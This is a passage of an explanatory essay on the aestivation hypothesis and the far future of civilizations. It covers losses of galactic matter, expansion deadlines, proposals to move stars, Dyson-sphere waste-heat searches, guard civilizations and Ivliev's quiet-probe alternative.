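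Some matter is also lost to black holes. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that about 2.5 percent of the gas that forms stars ends up in them. An agent can't build anything from that matter, though it may still be able to extract energy from the black holes or use them as a cold place to put waste heat.

To prevent this, a civilization would have to stop stars of more than about 25 solar masses from forming. Sandberg and colleagues suggested adding dust to the clouds that produce them. Dust helps a cloud cool quickly, so it breaks into many small stars instead of collapsing into a few large ones. In a galaxy that turns one solar mass of gas into stars each year, this would take a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust a year, or about three Earth masses. Stars in such a galaxy produce about 250 times that much heavy material. The civilization could also stir up a cloud with bursts of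 radiation. Disrupting a cloud of 50 solar masses would take about 4 × 10³⁷ joules by the paper's formula, or the Sun's output over 3,500 years, although the figure printed in the paper is a tenth of this.

Galaxies also lose gas in winds driven by young stars and central black holes. The amount is very uncertain, with estimates between 0.01 and 10 times the amount of gas that forms new stars. Probably less than 4 percent of this gas escapes a large galaxy's gravity, and fresh gas falling in may more than replace it. Sandberg and colleagues considered wrapping the Milky Way in a balloon of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The balloon would have a mass of 1.8 million Suns and would save only about ten times that much gas. Collecting the carbon would require mining about 400 million solar masses of stars or gas.

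Galaxies sometimes collide, which can throw out gas, stars and dark matter. They typically drift at 200 to 300 kilometres per second, so avoiding a collision means changing a galaxy's velocity by about that much. The only practical way is to throw part of its mass in the opposite direction. The mass that remains is

m₁ = m₀e^(−Δv/v),

where m₀ is the original mass, Δv is the change in velocity and v is the speed of the ejected material. Throwing out stars at 1,000 kilometres per second would use up 18 to 26 percent of the galaxy's mass. That is more than all its ordinary matter, because over 95 percent of a galaxy is dark matter. If the civilization could turn mass into a perfect beam of light, it would need only about 0.1 percent.

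Sandberg and colleagues give 10 and 3.5 percent for these two cases, which do not match the formula. From the second figure they concluded that avoiding a collision would use up practically all the ordinary matter. With 0.1 percent instead, avoiding it would use up about 2 percent, so the manoeuvre could be worthwhile for a civilization that had such a beam and expected to lose more than that in the collision.

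All these losses are small compared with the matter that an agent may never learn to use. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that stars make up less than 1 percent of the matter in a supercluster, while the thin gas between galaxies has 17 times the mass of the stars and dark matter has 100 times. Finding a way to collect that gas would be worth far more than saving starlight.

### How quickly galaxies move out of reach

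Expansion will eventually remove almost everything outside the Local Group, in which gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies. Whether gravity can hold a distant object depends on how much mass is pulling on it. Sandberg and colleagues cite a rule that an object stays bound if the mass pulling on it, in Suns, is more than

3 × 10¹² × r³,

where r is the distance in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). A group of 3 trillion Suns can therefore hold a galaxy about 3 million light-years away. A cluster a thousand times heavier can hold one only ten times farther out.

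Ord calculated that light leaving the Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its edge moves inwards by about a light-year every year, putting an average of three more galaxies out of reach forever. Each year's loss is about one part in 5 billion of what remains reachable.

By Ord's figures, a civilization that puts off its departure can still reach the following share of those galaxies.

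| Delay before setting out | Share still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

The last row follows from the rate of expansion. Distances between unbound galaxies will double about every 12 billion years, so the radius of the reachable region, measured in today's distances, will halve over the same time. After twelve or thirteen halvings, the radius will have shrunk from 16.5 billion light-years to about 3 million, roughly the size of the Local Group.

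Ord asked whether there is cause to rush and answered, "Not really." A civilization that travels at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth of the distance light can, and so a thousandth of the volume. Better spacecraft can therefore be worth a long delay. Waiting a billion years loses about 20 percent of the reachable galaxies, but an 8 percent increase in speed makes up for that loss. These figures assume that dark energy stays constant. If it faded, the loss would slow and might even stop.

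### Bringing the stars home, or moving to them

A civilization that wants more than the Local Group can offer could go and fetch it. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposed building Dyson spheres around distant stars and using the captured light to drive each star towards home. If all the light became energy of motion, a star of mass M and luminosity L would after a time t be moving at

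v = √(2Lt/M).

If all the energy a star like the Sun radiates in a billion years went into moving it, the star would reach 1.2 percent of the speed of light. Using a mirror to send all its light out in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, because light carries very little momentum for its energy. To go faster, the star would have to throw off gas or push against another star.

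Hooper found that the best stars to collect have 0.2 to 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier ones burn out on the way, and lighter ones give off too little energy to overcome the expansion. A civilization that started now and moved its stars at up to a tenth of the speed of light could gather them from as far as about 160 million light-years away. Thirty billion years from now, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as the Local Group would otherwise provide.

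This estimate is generous because it assumes that almost all of a star's light goes into moving it. If the star moves by throwing off gas, some of that energy goes into the gas instead, and the less gas it throws off, the smaller the share that moves the star. Hooper also assumed that the civilization reaches each star at the start of the star's life, and did not specify how the engine would work.

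Cooper and Rivera (2024), in *The Great Star Heist and the Race to Outrun Dark Energy*, describe a faster engine, the "star tug" that Alexander Svoronos proposed in 2020. It mines a star for propellant and could bring a Sun-like star to a quarter of the speed of light within a few million years. At that speed, the star's kinetic energy is about 3 percent of its mass-energy, but fusing all its hydrogen releases only 0.5 percent, so if fusion powered the tug, at most about a sixth of the star could arrive.

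In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, the astronomer Abraham Loeb (2018) objected that nobody knows how to move stars, and that Sun-like stars would burn out after about ten billion years anyway. He thought it simpler to travel to a rich cluster of galaxies, since gravity has already gathered the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways into each one, including many long-lived red dwarfs. The nearest such cluster, Virgo, is about 50 million light-years away, and the Coma cluster is six times as far.

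Moving is easier than hauling stars, but it has a deadline. By Ord's figures, a ship that averages 1 percent of the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within 165 million light-years, so the Coma cluster is already too far. The same ship would have to leave for the Virgo cluster within roughly 20 billion years. A ship that travels at nearly the speed of light could wait about 100 billion years.

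Sandberg and colleagues estimated the most that gathering could achieve. In their idealized case, a civilization turns part of the matter at each place into a perfect exhaust of light and uses it to send the rest home. Matter at distance r must travel at least as fast as expansion carries it away, a speed of v = H₀r, where H₀ is the present expansion rate. The fraction that arrives is

√((1 − v/c) / (1 + v/c)).

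The civilization would bring back 58 percent of the matter from regions receding at half the speed of light, and 23 percent from those receding at nine tenths of it. Across all distances, it would collect about 12,400 times the mass of its own supercluster.

That figure assumes the civilization has machines everywhere at once. If it first has to travel out at the speed of light, distant matter has receded further by the time it arrives, and the total falls to about 2,700 superclusters. The farthest matter it could bring back is then about 8.2 billion light-years away, which agrees with Ord's calculation that a traveller who has to return can go only half as far as light can reach.

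Both estimates count dark matter and thin gas as usable, and both ignore the mass needed to slow down on arrival. Without dark matter and gas to power the move, the yield falls about a hundredfold, and the energy needed to lift matter out of its own cluster's gravity reduces it further. For a civilization facing a deadline such as proton decay, the gain would be smaller than these multiples, because its total computation grows only as the three-quarter power of its energy. With 2,700 times the energy, it could do about 375 times the computation, unless it also built a larger radiator.

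It makes sense for an agent to gather matter only if it needs that matter in one place. An agent that only wants as much computation or happiness as possible can set up separate colonies where the matter already is.

### Who has a reason to hurry

Bostrom made the best-known argument about what is lost through delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He pointed out that a civilization spread across the stars could support an enormous population, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of happy lives. If each of 10¹³ stars could support ten billion people who live for a century, a century's delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or about 30 trillion for every second.

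Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years would lose only a small fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord argues similarly that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

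A survival-only agent doesn't count lives that others might have lived, so wasted matter is a loss to it only if it would have used the matter to live longer or more safely. In one second, the Sun emits enough energy to run the one-watt agent of the previous section for about 10¹⁹ years. But if that agent has a satiable goal and already holds the 7 kilograms of fuel that satisfy it, it loses nothing when the sunlight goes to waste. Scientific American's *How Will Our Species Survive in an Ever-Expanding Universe?* asserts that harnessing as many stars as possible will help a civilization whatever it wants to accomplish, but doing so would not help this agent.

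An agent that wants to live as long as possible does lose something by waiting. If matter lasts forever and nothing else threatens the agent, each galaxy that recedes out of reach shortens its longest possible life. If the agent can bring home whatever it reaches, each year of delay shortens that life by about one part in 5 billion. It should still spend a million years on safety first if doing so reduces its chance of dying early by more than one in 5,000.

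Proton decay would make delay matter even less. If protons last 10³⁴ years on average, an agent running on one watt would shorten its life by less than 2 percent if it lost half of a supercluster's ordinary matter. If the agent also faced a constant one-in-a-billion chance of destruction each year, distant galaxies would add practically nothing to its expected lifespan.

A civilization that plans to aestivate has more reason to start early. It needs to claim its matter before it sleeps for a trillion years, and it loses a large share of what it could have reached with each billion years it puts off expanding. If it can use only fusion, it should also consider putting out its stars, or at least storing gas before new stars form from it.

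Rivals could make collecting resources more urgent for everyone. Cooper and Rivera warn that waiting even one or two billion years might be too long if another civilization starts first. An agent with small needs should then secure enough nearby matter to live on, and can leave the rest to others if they let it keep its share.

The most pressing reason for a survival-only agent to act early is danger at home. An agent whose only copy orbits an unstable star should move or copy itself soon, whatever is happening to distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe could even help it. Ord notes that once groups of galaxies have separated, a disaster in one can no longer spread to another, so a single spreading disaster could not destroy copies in different groups. The agent would have to send out those copies before the groups become unreachable, which happens in about 150 billion years for the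 fastest ships and much sooner for slow ones.

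## What the sky says about waiting civilizations

If old civilizations gathered matter and went to sleep, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes, some of their work should be visible. Astronomers have searched millions of stars and galaxies for large-scale engineering and confirmed none. This is evidence against some kinds of waiting civilization, but in these searches other kinds would look the same as an empty universe.

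### What a sleeping civilization should leave behind

A civilization that saves matter for a colder future has a reason to keep it from scattering. Sandberg and colleagues therefore predict that astronomers should find either that the processes that permanently eject matter from galaxies and clusters are suppressed, or that gravitationally bound structures are heavier for their size than in standard cosmology. A civilization that kept its gas out of black holes and galactic winds would also leave fewer hot blue stars and bursts of star formation.

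Those bursts still happen, and by the paper's figures, one in a very bright infrared galaxy can throw out between 100 million and 10 billion solar masses of gas. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a civilization would intervene only where the matter saved was worth more to it than the effort. The test therefore depends on what each civilization values.

Sandberg and colleagues rule out two groups of civilizations in the part of the universe that astronomers have surveyed. The first group values all mass and energy, including dark matter, and would steer galaxies away from collisions. This would take 5 × 10¹⁴ times the Sun's output for a billion years, by the paper's estimate. The rocket formula in the previous section gives a smaller loss of mass, which reduces the power to about 1.5 × 10¹³ times the Sun's output, still some 500 times the light of the Milky Way.

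The other group wants as much matter as possible in one connected region, so these civilizations would pull galaxies together before cosmic expansion separated them. The exhaust would light up the surrounding gas. Sandberg and colleagues cite no dedicated survey for either activity and rely instead on nobody having noticed anything so bright.

Shining stars are also evidence against sleeping civilizations that can get energy from matter only by fusion. Sandberg and colleagues accept that sleepers would have put out or enclosed their stars if starlight were a serious loss, and that observations rule this out on a large scale. They consider the loss minor, but that holds only for a civilization that can turn any matter into energy.

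That leaves civilizations that have no interest in matter beyond their own galaxy or supercluster, and civilizations that spread widely but don't mind their parts losing contact with each other. A survival-only agent with a small store of resources belongs to the first group, which cannot by itself explain why the sky looks empty.

### Searching galaxies for waste heat

Most searches for civilizations that harvest starlight look for their waste heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that technology runs on free energy and that, because energy is conserved, whatever a civilization takes from its star must eventually leave as waste heat. Collectors at around room temperature would dim a galaxy's visible light and add a glow in the mid-infrared. The main source of data is WISE, a NASA telescope that mapped the whole sky at those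 wavelengths.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, took the simplest approach. They set an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat by treating all its light in the two longest WISE wavelengths as possible waste heat and adding a margin for error. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, instead modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole from ultraviolet to infrared, and checked whether adding collectors improved the fit. They tested the method by inserting artificial signals 1,419 times. The table also includes two older galaxy searches that they summarize.

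| Search | Galaxies or sources | What it could have revealed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | About 100,000 | Collectors taking at least 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight | None |
| *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, 2016 | About 3 million | Galaxies completely enclosed and barely warmer than the background radiation | None |
| Huang and colleagues, January 2026 | 19,617 | Gives ceilings only, typically 2 to 3 percent of the Milky Way's starlight | Not designed to detect |
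| Curtis and colleagues, August 2026 | 129 | Warm collectors taking 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation, or about 20 percent in spirals | None |

Huang and colleagues also concluded that at most about 1 in 6,000 nearby galaxies could be turning 21 percent or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 K. Their data do not support a limit that strong, because they counted a galaxy as checked only if their upper limit on this heat was below the threshold. A galaxy that really had such collectors would therefore have been excluded. About 5 percent of the sample, some 980 galaxies, have upper limits above the threshold. Most are probably just dusty, but this method cannot confirm that.

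The limit from Curtis and colleagues is weaker but better founded. They recovered 112 of the 129 test signals in which collectors took a quarter of the starlight. They found no real signals of this kind, which implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of similar galaxies have such collectors. For collectors that take 5 percent of the starlight, the limit rises to 14.6 percent.

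Dust is the main difficulty. In the galaxy M77, which has a bright black hole wrapped in dust, the model's first estimate was that collectors absorbed 18 percent of the starlight. When Curtis and colleagues left out the galaxy's centre, the estimate for the rest fell to 10 percent, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The heat came mostly from the centre, whereas heat from real collectors would be spread across the whole disk, as the stars are.

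A search is unlikely to find a partly settled galaxy. Even at a thousandth to a hundredth of the speed of light, settlers could cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, so Curtis and colleagues expect nearly every galaxy to be either unsettled or fully settled.

### Seven candidate stars

Searches of individual stars can find much smaller projects. *Project Hephaistos* (2024) reports seven candidates from a search of five million stars for partial Dyson spheres. All were red dwarfs within about 1,000 light-years that seemed to give off far more infrared light than expected. The excess matched what collectors at roughly 100 to 275 K would emit if they captured 7 to 17 percent of each star's light.

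Follow-up work has steadily removed the candidates from consideration. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied the seven and three similar stars and found that all ten were ordinary red dwarfs. This made a young star's dusty disk an unlikely source of the extra infrared light. A distant, dusty galaxy almost directly behind a star could still supply it, because WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds.

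Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of the candidates, D and E. Each star has a background galaxy about one arcsecond away, and neither shows any sign of excess heat of its own. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong evidence of background sources for B and C, and earlier radio observations had revealed one behind G. That accounts for five of the ten stars. The evidence is suggestive for A and marginal for F, H and J, while candidate I shows no obvious contamination. But the archival check also found nothing suspicious about D, so its clean result for I is only weak evidence that no background source is there.

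The original team had expected few such coincidences. About 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The team applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applied to all five million stars, the rate gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this number unrealistic too, because other checks would have rejected many of those cases. They think faint, dusty galaxies could plausibly explain every candidate.

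### How much this says about sleepers

All these searches depend on waste heat, and a sleeping civilization produces almost none. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that nearly any number of such civilizations could hide in the outskirts of our galaxy. The searches are about equally likely to find nothing whether or not these civilizations exist, so the null results should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely they are to exist.

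Even if a civilization guarded every star system in a galaxy, its stations could be far too faint to detect. In an online discussion of Sandberg and colleagues' paper, one reader imagined a watching station in every system, each running on about two gigawatts of solar power. In a galaxy of 100 billion systems, the stations would together give off less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The typical upper limit that Huang and colleagues set for a galaxy is about 10¹⁵ times that total.

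Darkness also would not prove that a civilization was asleep, because an active one could be just as dark if Bennett and colleagues are right that an agent can work now and contain its heat. A survival-only agent that uses one watt is undetectable whether it is awake or asleep.

The searches put an upper limit on how many civilizations are visibly using large amounts of starlight. The aestivation hypothesis has to explain why there are so few of these, as well as why waiting civilizations are invisible.

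### One impatient civilization would be enough

Sandberg and colleagues admit that a single unusual civilization, or a group within one, could undermine the explanation by building something visible. Several readers in the online discussion made the same objection. One added that civilizations that spread and use resources quickly should outgrow those that wait.

The paper answers that a civilization could enforce restraint. Before sleeping, it would leave machines to stop its own members from starting early and newcomers from consuming its matter, for example by banning self-copying probes. Civilizations that mature would tend to be well coordinated, because one that couldn't control its members might not survive its own dangerous technologies. If a civilization's domain were large enough, its rules would look like universal agreement to anyone living inside it.

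That domain would have to be very large and very old. Half the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are more than about 270 million light-years away, and astronomers see them as they were when the light left. To control them by then, a civilization starting near the Milky Way would have to have set out more than 500 million years ago, even at nearly the speed of light. The 2016 search reached galaxies like ours out to about 2.3 billion light-years, which would require a start roughly 4 billion years ago. That is much longer than the billion-year lead Sandberg and colleagues consider ample for taking over a supercluster. Several civilizations might instead have imposed similar rules independently, but that coincidence would still need explaining.

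One reader also saw a contradiction, since the guards should have no reason to care whether someone else collects the starlight if the amount lost during the wait is trivial. The paper has a partial answer: newcomers might go on to consume the matter itself, which is worth over a thousand times as much as the light. But this gives the guards no reason to forbid a Dyson sphere that only catches light.

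The argument for waiting also doesn't explain why sleeping civilizations wouldn't build equipment to collect energy. A civilization that always wants more should collect even a small amount of energy if the equipment uses less than it gathers, and self-copying machines would keep the energy needed to build it low. The hypothesis therefore fits best if sleepers gain little from extra resources or have some reason to stay hidden, which are both possible but don't follow from the argument for waiting.

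### Guards and rivals

Machines left on guard have to work for about a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues argue that they could, because deep space is a stable environment and backup copies can make up for accidents. But the guards must also be able to fight, and in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* Hanson expected that to take substantial activity. The figure of two gigawatts per star system suggests that such activity could stay invisible, but not that it would be enough for defense.

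An unguarded store of resources would tempt latecomers, but the threat from outside would end before the wait did. In about 120 billion years, the expansion of the universe will isolate a typical cluster, and no outsider will be able to reach it. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization could eventually stop guarding its borders. It would still need guards to deal with new civilizations that arose inside the cluster.

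Threatening to destroy the stored resources would not deter an attacker that wanted them destroyed. The paper's example is a civilization devoted to reducing suffering, which might attack a neighbour that planned to create a great deal of it.

The size of the store also affects how attractive it is to attackers. Sandberg and colleagues applied a standard model of warfare, in which an army's fighting strength grows as the square of its numbers, to a spherical domain under attack from all sides. The domain's value grows as the cube of its radius, while the resources needed to conquer it grow only as the square. A domain ten times as wide is therefore 1,000 times as valuable but takes only 100 times the resources to conquer. In this model, a small store offers attackers less value for the resources needed to conquer it, which favours a survival-only agent that keeps little.

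### Why has nobody stopped us?

Sandberg and colleagues note that the simplest way to control young civilizations is to prevent them from arising, but that this cannot have happened here, since humanity exists. Any guards watching this region must therefore tolerate newcomers up to some level of technology, and then either hold them back or bring them into the older civilization.

A reader asked why the guards would wait, when diverting one small meteor centuries ago would have removed the problem. Another replied that if they had, nobody would be here to ask. This explains why people would not observe strict guards, but it doesn't make lenient guards more likely to exist.

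In the most developed answer in the discussion, the first civilization gains little from each further increase in computation. It could leave newcomers a trillionth of its resources at almost no loss, let them flourish at home, and intercept their probes if they spread too far. Civilizations unknown to each other would then not need to agree, because only the first would have to be patient and generous. But such a civilization would also have little reason to claim so much of the universe, except to make itself safe.

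Sandberg and colleagues also consider what our own place in time implies. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers. This supports aestivation if waiting allows vastly more minds in the end. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, past, present and future. If most of those live after the wait, it is surprising to find ourselves so early, which suggests that the large future may never come. Sandberg and colleagues add that both assumptions might favour a stranger conclusion, that we are a simulation of history running in that far future. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right, and the first favours any theory with enough observers, so it gives weak support to aestivation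 in particular.

### Quiet expansion without the wait

A dark sky has other possible explanations, and in one recent proposal civilizations expand without going to sleep. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, published in June 2026, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev argues that once AI systems can run, repair and extend industry away from a civilization's home planet, sending small probes to other stars costs so little that some civilizations would certainly do it, if only to protect their knowledge from disaster. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach every star system within about 100 light-years. The probes would be small and mostly dormant, and would rarely communicate, so they would leave no visible glow.

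Ivliev expresses the reasoning as

pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any risk justifies them. This leaves out the danger that the probes themselves create. If they add a chance q of destruction, for example by provoking a rival, the condition becomes (p − q)V > c. When q is larger than p, no value of V can make the launch worthwhile.

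Ivliev applies the single-exception objection to every theory in which all civilizations stay at home. Because one old civilization could have seeded a large region within millions of years, he concludes that probably none within reach of the solar system ever got that far. He considers this simpler than supposing they all hide or hold back. Their absence, rather than their quietness, would then explain the silence. Quietness mainly affects where to look, which would be on the Moon, among the asteroids, in stable orbits and around nearby planets.

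Ivliev allows that a civilization might both wait and send probes, so finding a dormant machine in the solar system would not by itself decide between the two ideas. Other observations would distinguish them better.

| Observation | If an old civilization is waiting and guarding this region | If Ivliev is right |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies lose less matter than known physics predicts | Expected, if the matter is worth saving | Not expected |
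| A machine near Earth contains archives or instruments but no means of defence | Unlikely to be a guard | The kind of probe he describes |
| Thorough searches of the solar system find nothing | Counts against guards stationed here | Supports his view that no old civilization got this far |
| Humanity's own probes spread freely between the stars | Counts strongly against enforced restraint | Expected |

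Searches of the solar system can begin now, but a small inactive object would be hard to find, and guards might be stationed farther away. The last test, sending out probes that can copy themselves, would be the most decisive. If the probes settled one star system after another and nothing stopped them, it would be hard to argue that anyone was enforcing restraint in this part of the galaxy. Humanity would first have to be able to run industry in space without supplies from Earth, which Ivliev roughly estimates is 50 to 200 years away.
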